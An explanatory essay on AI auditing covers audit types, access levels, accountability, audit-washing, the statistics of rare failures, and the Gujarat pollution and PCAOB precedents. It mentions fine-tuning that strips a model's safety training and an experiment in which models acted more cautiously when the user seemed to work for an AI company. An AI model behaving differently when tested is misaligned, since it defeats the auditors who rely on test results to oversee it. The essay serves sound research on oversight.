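# Auditing AI at scale and holding audit findings to account

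## What an AI audit is and what makes one accountable

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria and reports what they find. The system may be a program that ranks job applicants, a facial recognition product, a welfare agency's fraud detector or a large language model. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists ethics, fairness, transparency, accountability, security and performance among the things auditors look at. Journalists and academics carried out many of the best-known early audits. Consulting firms now sell audits, and New York City and the European Union have written them into law. It remains unclear whether auditing can keep up with the number, speed and reach of AI systems, and whether anyone has to answer for what auditors find.

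The term "audit" is used loosely. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) calls the field "muddled and imprecise". *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a 2022 paper from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, points out that "audit" in a law may mean a company's review of itself or a rigorous review by independent auditors with access to the data.

### Audits, evaluations, risk assessments and certificates

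An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An auditor may use evaluations but also judges claims, records and practices. Suppose a company says that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and that no single employee can copy the model. An evaluator could test the refusals. An auditor would also check whether the tested version is the one customers use, whether the access logs support the claim about copying, and whether the company left bad results out of its summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, makes a similar distinction. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give others assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

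A risk assessment looks ahead to what could go wrong. Canada's government, for example, has its agencies complete an impact assessment when they start to design an automated system and again before they start using it. The result is a list of hazards and precautions, often written by the people who want the system. A certificate is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard, so that others can rely on it without checking the evidence. An audit can lead to a certificate, but it can also end in a long report with no pass or fail.

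*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines audits broadly, counting algorithmic risk assessment and certification among its five types. A narrower definition that excludes both seems better for questions about accountability, because a company can complete a risk assessment without any outsider judging its conduct, and a certificate may include very little about how its issuer reached the decision.

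### Who does the auditing

The auditee is the organisation whose system or conduct an audit examines. In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff do the work. In a commissioned audit, the auditee engages outsiders and gives them access. In an uncommissioned audit, outsiders such as researchers or journalists do the work without an agreement with the auditee.

Much of the literature uses numbers instead, but "third-party" has more than one meaning. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022), a study of AI auditors, calls internal audits first-party, commissioned audits second-party and uncommissioned audits third-party. Brundage and colleagues use "third-party" for independent auditors to whom a company gives deep access to non-public information, which requires an agreement with the company. Most laws use the term that way too. So a "third-party" auditor may have no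 dealings with the company, or may be an outside firm the company hired.

The researchers Wilson and Mislove, working as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. They presented the study at an academic conference, and pymetrics advertised it as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Many members of the conference's community objected in an open letter because the company had paid for the study and several pymetrics employees were co-authors.

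Internal auditors have the most access and can act earliest. They can read the training data, interview the engineers and advise managers to drop a product before anyone has used it. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. That case made headlines in 2018, but companies seldom publish what their own auditors find or whether anyone acted on it.

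Uncommissioned auditors usually work from a product's outputs, and only after release, when the harm may already have happened, but they are much freer to publish. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica analysed a commercial scoring system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants at higher rates than white ones. The law can still hinder such work. A journalist who collects data from websites told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "constantly hangs as a specter" over the work. The journalist said this even after a federal court had ruled that researchers who planned to break websites' terms of service to study discrimination would not be committing a crime under the Act.

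A commissioned auditor's contract sets what they see, when they start and what they may publish, and its terms are often restrictive. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58 per cent of commissioned auditors lacked data or technical access that they needed, against 50 per cent of uncommissioned auditors and none of the internal ones. The groups were too small (16, 11 and 12 people) for the difference between 58 and 50 per cent to be meaningful. Still, being hired seems to have done strikingly little to get these auditors the access they needed.

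### The steps of an internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes how an internal audit could run from start to finish. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. They divide the audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate the process with an imaginary consultancy working on two projects, a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

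During scoping, the auditors do little with the system itself. They read the product request, confirm which principles the company has committed itself to, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. During mapping, they chart who built what, interview the engineers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists foreseeable failures so that testers can start with the worst. For the child-abuse tool, these failures include false alarms, which may break up a family, and missed cases, which may end in a child's death.

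Next the auditors collect documents ("artifacts"). The important ones are model cards, which describe how a model performs for different groups of people, and datasheets, which describe where the data came from. In the photo booth case, the datasheet shows that about 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The auditors then test the system with inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list, and make a chart that ranks each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The photo booth might get a model trained on more varied faces and a screen that asks for permission first, while the child-abuse project might stall or end.

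Raji and colleagues' procedure is thorough and would catch things that no outsider could. Its weakness is that it checks a company against the company's own principles. Under the German Marshall Fund's definitions, it would hardly count as an audit, because the Fund reserves that word for checks against someone else's standards and calls the rest assessments. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors "necessarily share an organizational interest" with the people they examine, and that the work can turn into reputation management. They hope the audit records will help outside auditors later, but that depends on the company handing them over.

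### Black-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can only put inputs into a system and look at the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (its internal states as it processes an input), and train the model further. In the broad sense, white-box access includes data and records as well. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to those "outside-the-box" and uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the system's internals.

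Queries alone could easily miss dangerous knowledge that a model has been trained not to reveal. Suppose a language model learns instructions for a crime from the internet, and its developer then trains it to refuse questions on the subject. An auditor with black-box access asks in five hundred different ways, gets five hundred refusals and reports no problem. An auditor with white-box access can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more on new examples, and check whether it then answers. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost entirely. Dangerous knowledge that remains in a model after safety training matters if someone steals the weights, or if the developer releases them or sells fine-tuning as a service.

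Without further assumptions, no finite number of good outputs can prove that a model lacks a fault, although one bad output is enough to prove that it has one. Evidence from inside the model can help show that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor might test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. If a classifier cannot predict from the model's internal states whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is better evidence against political pandering than many harmless conversations. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading internal states are imperfect.

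*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for auditing through queries, which show how a system actually behaves, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer of the risks of deeper access. It concludes that an informative audit requires at least black-box access, which is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that such access is not enough for a rigorous audit. How much access an auditor needs probably depends on the claim. The outputs alone may be enough to report a fault, but vouching for a system requires much more. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to mark such differences in confidence.

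Developers reasonably worry about leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, or through an interface that runs their tests on the model without letting them copy it.

### What it takes for someone to answer

An auditor with complete access can still write a report that nobody acts on. A definition of accountability from the study of government helps identify what is missing. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a paper about the European Union, Bovens (2007) found that "accountability" had come to mean anything good about an institution. He proposed defining it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, a professional body or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

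Some scholars would drop the last condition, the possibility of consequences, but Bovens keeps it because it separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences need not be fines; public embarrassment can count. Transparency isn't enough for accountability either, because a company can publish everything it has without any particular person being in a position to question it.

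Whoever uncovers a fault also need not be the one who imposes consequences. Many national audit offices can expose waste but cannot stop it. Parliament puts pressure on the minister, who puts pressure on the head of the agency. Most AI auditors can likewise expose problems but not stop them, and there may be no equivalent of parliament to act on their findings. A finding is accountable, then, when a named party must answer for it to someone who can question that party and impose consequences.

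"Named" matters because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. When many people have contributed to a decision, outsiders struggle to work out whom to blame. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe how AI vendors blame their clients for misusing the software, while clients blame vendors for selling them a flawed model. Of the people they surveyed, 86 per cent held both responsible.

Bovens asks of any arrangement who must give account, to whom, about what and why. An audit puts one more person between the actor and the forum, so the list for audits comes out a little differently:

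1. Who sets the criteria? The forum needs a standard to judge by. If the auditee wrote it, a clean result means only that the auditee kept its own rules.
2. Who chooses and pays the auditor? *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to precedents for auditors whose judgement suffered because the auditee had selected, paid or employed them. The best evidence on this comes from outside AI, from company accounts and factory pollution.
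3. What may the auditor see? Nobody can ask the auditee to explain a fault that the auditor had no means of finding.
4. Who reads the result? This decides whether there is a forum at all.
5. What happens after a bad finding? Someone must have the power to impose a cost or demand a change, and the auditee must know it.

One missing answer can make the other four useless. Suppose a health ministry sets rules for software that decides which discharged patients get a follow-up call. The ministry picks the auditor, pays the bill and secures access to the vendor's model and data. It can also suspend any product that breaks the rules. The auditor correctly finds that the software ranks recent immigrants too low because it treats past calls to the clinic as a sign of need, and these patients rarely phone. But under the confidentiality terms, the report goes only to the vendor, where a product manager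 puts it on the list for next year. The ministry never asks about the finding because it doesn't know there is one. The hospitals keep using the rankings, and the patients who get no call don't know why.

### What auditors believe in and what they do

Costanza-Chock and colleagues looked at how far real audits fall short. They listed 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to algorithmic audits, received 152 replies to a survey and interviewed ten leading figures. Fifty-six of the survey respondents had taken part in an audit, and the others were mainly researchers and advocates.

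Ninety-five per cent of survey respondents wanted the law to require audits, though they split over whether to cover every system or only high-stakes ones. Eighty-two per cent wanted the law to require disclosure of the results, or at least the key figures. But of 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and only four to actual results. Nineteen of 46 called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, but only two could point to documentation that they had done so.

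What happened after the audits was no better. Twenty-eight of 43 auditors had an unmet need for a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time. Eighty per cent had recommended changes that the auditee did not make. (That is the share of auditors who had this experience, not the share of recommendations that failed.)

The interviews suggest why. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, said she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". Others described companies that preferred not to look for problems. A company that knows its model discriminates may have to act on it, and several interviewees said lawyers saw ignorance as a form of protection.

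The survey's numbers are small, and most replies came from the United States. A missing link may also reflect a confidentiality clause more than an auditor's neglect. The survey was done before New York City's audit requirement took effect, so it describes a field with almost no legal duties. It is still good evidence that auditors' own convictions were not enough to secure disclosure or repairs when the auditee could refuse both.

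### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer or fairer than it is. The German Marshall Fund likens it to greenwashing and gives examples that involve different problems. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, advertised an audit by O'Neil's firm. Critics said the company misrepresented the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. In Google's case, the problem was the criteria. US regulators often require companies to undergo outside privacy assessments as part of a settlement, and these measure a company against its own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although court rulings suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law during the period it covered.

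*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal auditing is especially prone to this, and that outside auditing is better only if it has credible standards. Making audits compulsory would not solve the problem by itself. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the auditing company Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a legal requirement could attract a rush of "disingenuous businesses" to meet the demand.

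An honest and public audit can also make a company look accountable when it isn't. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a partner at a law firm. Their 89-page report of July 2020 was scathing, and described the company's decisions to leave up certain posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". But no outside standard defined a pass or a fail, and nobody could compel Facebook to respond. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, called the findings "the beginning of the journey" and said that Facebook would not make every change the auditors wanted. A little over a year later, revelations by the whistleblower Frances Haugen brought renewed criticism of the same shortcomings.

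## The argument that oversight must grow with deployment

Facebook's civil rights audit took about two years and covered one company. AI systems are at work in far more places than auditors could visit at that pace. The argument that oversight has to grow along with them goes roughly like this:

1. The more people use an AI system, the more of them each of its faults can reach.
2. An audit takes a roughly fixed number of expert hours.
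3. So unless there are more auditors, or audits become cheaper, a growing share of AI use will go unexamined.

A model whose failure rate stays the same will fail more often as it answers more queries. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice about medicines once in a million answers will do so about once a day at a million answers a day, and about a thousand times a day at a billion.

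The claim about hours is true of each audit, but one audit may cover many decisions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article on how American law should treat the government's use of AI, points out that agencies can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If auditors find that a benefits calculator applies the rules correctly, they don't need to audit it again for each applicant, as long as the calculator stays the same and the new cases resemble the ones they tested.

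Training more auditors may not lead to more auditing if nobody can require companies to hire them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which is about the use of AI to do AI research, defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. It treats the capacity for oversight separately, because an organisation with enough staff and tools may still skip the work to save money.

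### What is growing

How much of their work auditors can reuse depends on whether the number of developers, model versions, deployments or individual uses is growing. Few companies can afford to train the most capable general-purpose models, so auditors could visit all of these frontier developers. Each releases several model versions a year, so there may be a few dozen to examine. There are billions of individual uses, but an auditor can sample them.

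Deployments are harder to count. A deployment is a system at work in a particular setting, so the same language model might be answering questions about housing benefit in one city and summarising medical notes in another. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) report in *The Law of Evaluation* that US federal agencies listed 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than double the number in 2023. Caputo gives 3,611 for the 2025 inventory, more than double the 2024 figure. These are one government's own lists, and they leave out companies, hospitals and schools.

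Buyers of AI systems could do some of this checking themselves, since they know the setting and are already there, but contracts sometimes prevent it. Ho and colleagues describe a startup that offered its AI platform to a prominent law school, with experts in AI governance on its faculty, under terms that forbade any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations, but a buyer with fewer lawyers might not have noticed it.

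### What a clean test result can prove

An auditor who runs n independent tests and sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so a failure rate above about 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of 95 per cent or more.

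Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces bounds of this kind back to 1934, and cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on the very large number of trials needed to show a very small failure rate.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applied the rule to eight sets of prompts that testers use to try to provoke harmful answers. One set, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts, and a model that answers harmfully once in a thousand times would still get a clean result on it 73 per cent of the time. Ruling out that rate takes about 3,000 prompts, but the largest set had 2,100. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred takes 299, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many. These tests can therefore catch common faults but provide little evidence about rare ones.

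Now suppose people will tolerate H harmful events among N uses, a rate of H/N. Setting 3/n equal to H/N gives n = 3N/H, so for a fixed H, the number of tests grows in proportion to use. With a billion uses a day and ten tolerated harms a day, the tolerated rate is one in 100 million, and the auditor needs about 300 million clean tests. An expert who spent one minute judging each answer would need about 2,500 working years. Software can judge answers much faster, which is one reason people are interested in using AI systems to audit other AI systems.

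But n grows with use only because H stays fixed. If people instead tolerate a fixed rate of one harm per 100 million uses, then 300 million tests are enough whether there are a billion uses a day or ten billion. For ordinary mistakes a fixed rate seems reasonable, since the benefits also grow with use. People judge the safety of air travel similarly, per flight or per mile. But for a harm like an engineered epidemic, the total is what matters. If only a single event is tolerable over some period, H is 1, and the auditor needs three times as many tests as there will be uses in the whole period, which is infeasible.

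The rule of three gives only a minimum number of tests. A system with exactly half the tolerated failure rate would still fail at least once in 78 per cent of test runs of that size, so an auditor who requires zero failures would usually reject it even though it is good enough. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on the testing of AI systems, sizes its tests to limit the risk of both passing a bad system and failing a good one, which takes more tests.

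All of this assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor draws them at random from real use. Five hundred rewordings of one question are not five hundred independent tests. Real use is also hard to imitate before release, because nobody yet knows what people will ask, and some of them will be looking for weaknesses. Models may also behave differently when tested. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but a small effect is enough to make an estimate of one in 100 million unreliable.

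Auditors can manage with fewer tests by extrapolating from the results. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for predicting failures at deployment scale from orders of magnitude fewer queries. This makes the problem much more tractable, but the forecast is reliable only to the extent that the test queries resemble real ones.

The usual response to this arithmetic is to treat real use as the sample. With a billion uses a day, a fault that occurs once in 100 million uses will occur about ten times on the first day, in the conditions that matter. Incident reports and live monitoring can reveal it. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose building auditing around this idea. Their auditor would keep estimating how often a deployed system breaks a stated limit, such as one on fairness or safety, as the system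 and its users change. They acknowledge that the information needed to tell whether an output was right may arrive late or not at all.

Sampling real interactions finds a fault only after members of the public have encountered it. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the method "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". That hardly matters when the fault is a wrong restaurant recommendation, but it means sampling can't be the main safeguard against an AI helping someone with a biological weapon.

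### How quickly an audit goes out of date

In 2025 Anthropic released new Claude models on six dates, in February, May, August, September, October and November. The last three fell within eight weeks. An auditor who finished a yearly review in March would have examined the February model, and at least five more releases would have followed before the next review. Illinois now requires yearly audits of large developers. According to *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026), a bill before the Massachusetts legislature would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months, which is half as often as Anthropic released models in 2025.

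Counting releases probably exaggerates the problem, because much of what an auditor examines changes slowly. A new model doesn't change who can overrule the safety team or how the company stores its weights. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about behaviour may become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and as people use it differently. They propose periodic deep reviews for things like governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for what changes daily. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer apply.

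Tying reviews to significant changes seems much better than a fixed calendar. But someone must decide when a change is big enough to count, and the developer will know about the change first. Caputo considers a similar question for government agencies and proposes a legal test for when updating a model amounts to changing the rule the agency applies. Without a test of this kind, a developer could avoid reviews by calling every new model a minor update.

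### How many auditors a government would need

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, tried to work out which audits of advanced AI a government should carry out itself, and how many people that would take. They compared nine industries. Eight were American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was large online platforms in the EU. They scored each industry on seven factors, including how severe and uncertain its risks are, how hard its products are to check, how sensitive the information is and how few companies dominate the market. They then looked at who audits each industry.

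Some of the measures are crude, such as using the number of Google News results to measure public concern and salaries to measure how specialised the auditors' skills are. Still, the pattern makes sense. Governments do more of the auditing themselves where the risks are grave and there are few companies, as in aviation and nuclear power. Private parties do most of the auditing of radio devices, because the devices are too numerous and varied for an agency to check them all and a bad one does limited harm.

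Stein and colleagues derive from this a procedure for dividing up the work. A policymaker first asks how critical the audit is. If the risks are poorly understood or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone it appoints. Otherwise the choice depends on the volume of work and the skills required, and a high volume favours private firms. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies be directly involved in testing models for critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, especially where testers need to see inside the model. Private firms under public supervision could audit governance, most security practices and performance on standard benchmarks.

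For staffing, they counted the US government employees who do audit work in each industry and scaled the numbers by revenue to an AI industry worth $25 billion, its size in the US in 2024:

| Industry | Government audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |
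| Company accounts | under 30 | under 30 |

They conclude that if advanced AI is as critical as the industries at the top of the table, a country like the US would need hundreds of public auditors. They call the figures rough approximations, and the nuclear row shows why, since scaling by revenue turns about 40 people into as many as 2,000. This scaling also assumes that auditing has to grow in proportion to the industry, so the estimate can't be evidence that it does. The comparison describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works.

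An extended version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), includes a second estimate, made task by task. Eleven people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits estimated the staff needed to audit one new model or major update. If the risks prove critical, they expected four kinds of work to take 10 to 100 person-months each: attacks on the model by outside experts, attempts to draw out its dangerous capabilities, studies of how people interact with it, and studies of its wider effects on society. The total is 40 to 400 person-months per model. Anthropic had six release dates in 2025, so auditing its models at that rate would take 20 to 200 people working all year. Auditing six developers with the same release pace would take 120 to 1,200. This range is very wide but, like the first estimate, suggests a need for hundreds of people.

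A few hundred public employees is not many by the standards of aviation, but finding them may be harder than the number suggests. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs every role the development team has, because it can't audit a role it lacks. If he is right, auditors have to recruit the same kinds of specialists as the companies they examine.

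Stein and colleagues also left out audits of products. The hundreds of people they describe would examine developers and their models but would not visit the city housing office or the hospital.

### Ways to audit less

If auditors examine the few developers thoroughly, they may not need to audit each of the many deployments built on those developers' models. A fault in a widely used model reaches every product that contains it, so one repair at the source can replace thousands of repairs downstream. Developers also hold the weights and training records that a rigorous audit requires.

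An audit of the developer would miss any fault that arises where the model is deployed. Vadlamani and colleagues note that a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system, with its own data, software and human users, and that any of these can fail or change. In the earlier example of software that decides which patients get a follow-up call, the fault lay in treating past phone calls as a sign of need, so an audit of the company that trained the underlying model would have found nothing wrong. Many systems that make important decisions about people contain no frontier model.

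Governments have so far built more capacity to examine models than to examine deployments. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) observes that no institute in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes has a mandate to monitor systems already in use. It concludes that the systems that allocate welfare, health care and farm credit are "essentially exempt from scrutiny". This is a fair description of what the safety institutes leave out, but it is too sweeping overall because some national audit offices do examine such systems.

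Another proposal is to rank systems by risk and audit only the riskiest. US agencies marked 445 of their 3,611 AI uses as "high-impact", so auditing only those would cut the number of uses to audit by almost nine-tenths. The EU's AI law also sorts systems by risk, though it lets the makers of many high-risk systems do their own assessments. Ranking is surely necessary, because experts should not spend hours auditing a program that sorts meeting notes.

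Auditing only high-impact uses reduces the amount of work, but the work still grows. If one use in eight is high-impact and the total number of uses doubles every year, the number of audits also doubles every year. This approach also misses high-impact uses that were wrongly given a lower label. An agency that labels its own system has a reason to label it low, and it may later start using the system for more serious work. A new government can also change the categories. Ho and colleagues describe how the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels with the single category of high-impact AI.

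The cheapest option is to wait for harm, collect reports of it and make someone pay. Liability has an advantage over auditing because it gives the company a reason to look for faults that no auditor has thought of. It works well when the harm is quick, visible and easy to trace, as when a delivery robot hits a cyclist. But no company could pay for a catastrophe, and the payment would come too late. Liability is also less effective when a vendor and its client can each blame the other.

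It also misses harm that no victim can see. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 12 per cent of qualified women and 10 per cent of qualified men. A rejected woman cannot know whether she would have got the job as a man, so she has nothing to report or sue over. The difference appears only in the totals, and a good chance of distinguishing it from luck requires the records of about 3,800 qualified women and as many qualified men. The employer may have those records but has little reason to check them.

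## How auditors of company accounts and factory pollution were kept honest

An employer that had to hire an auditor to check those records would probably prefer one who found nothing. Auditors may lose clients by reporting bad news and gain them by being known as lenient. Even without bribes, strict auditors run out of work if clients drift towards those who bother them least.

Car inspections are a simple example of auditors depending on the people they audit. *Outsider Oversight* cites research that found drivers were much less likely to return to an emissions testing station that had given them a bad result. Stations with more chances to sell drivers other services were also more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. An experiment in India tested the effect of removing auditors' dependence on the people they audit.

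### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to undergo a yearly environmental audit since the High Court ordered it in 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

Plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, under rules that looked strict. The state set the pollution limits, and the regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose their certification. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit (then about $480), while a proper audit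 of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to scrap the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them, and lost.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old arrangement and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which had four parts:

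1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

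Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at a sample of plants under the old arrangement, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these plants were over the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

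Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit under the old arrangement, compared with about 5 per cent under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement can't have come just from better firms signing up for it.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants with the new arrangement. This figure is less reliable than the one for false reports. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough that it could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also accounted for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between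 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The worst polluters cleaned up, but plants slightly over the limit mostly carried on as before. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70 per cent of cases above ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed what plants did only where the plants had reason to fear punishment.

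The trial can't show which of the four parts produced the effect, because the plants got all four together and there were too few plants to test each part separately. Reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new scheme just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised one. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

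Some people who cite the experiment credit one part of the package for the effect of the whole. *Outsider Oversight*, for example, summarises it as showing that audits were more accurate when a common pool paid for them. The trial lasted only two years, and in a longer one the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they checked. Still, the trial is unusually good evidence that auditors who file false reports under one set of incentives will mostly tell the truth under another.

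### Enron and the regulator of auditors

The United States tried a different remedy for auditors of company accounts. Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after overstating its profits by $1.5 billion. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, and Andersen could have lost both fees by disputing the accounts. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators began to look into the company, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist.

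Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit, required audit firms to rotate the partner in charge of each audit, and moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards, inspects auditors' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets and oversees the PCAOB, had wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

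American companies still choose and pay their auditors. The Act introduced something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, but not the other three changes made there. Public companies and brokers do pay fees into a central pool, but that money funds the PCAOB's inspectors, not the auditors.

Checks of this kind seem to improve audits even on their own, though Duflo and colleagues' reasoning implies that they should do little. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study which found that auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than auditors, mostly of foreign companies, whom the PCAOB was not allowed to inspect. One reason may be that a false report can harm an accounting firm much more than it harms a pollution auditor. A firm with thousands of clients and a famous name has a lot to lose, as Andersen's collapse showed.

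### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects firms with at least 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors don't redo the whole audit. They pick some of a firm's audits, concentrate on areas such as revenue or inventory, and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion it signed. The most serious faults go into Part I.A of a public report. The share of inspected audits with such a fault is the deficiency rate, and Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest figures for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

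| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The first four, known as the Big Four, had a combined rate of 8 per cent in 2025, down from 20 per cent in 2024. Smaller firms do worse. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB expected a rate of 39 per cent for 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023.

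Inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky, so these rates don't describe the average audit. A deficiency means that the auditor did too little to check the accounts, but the accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

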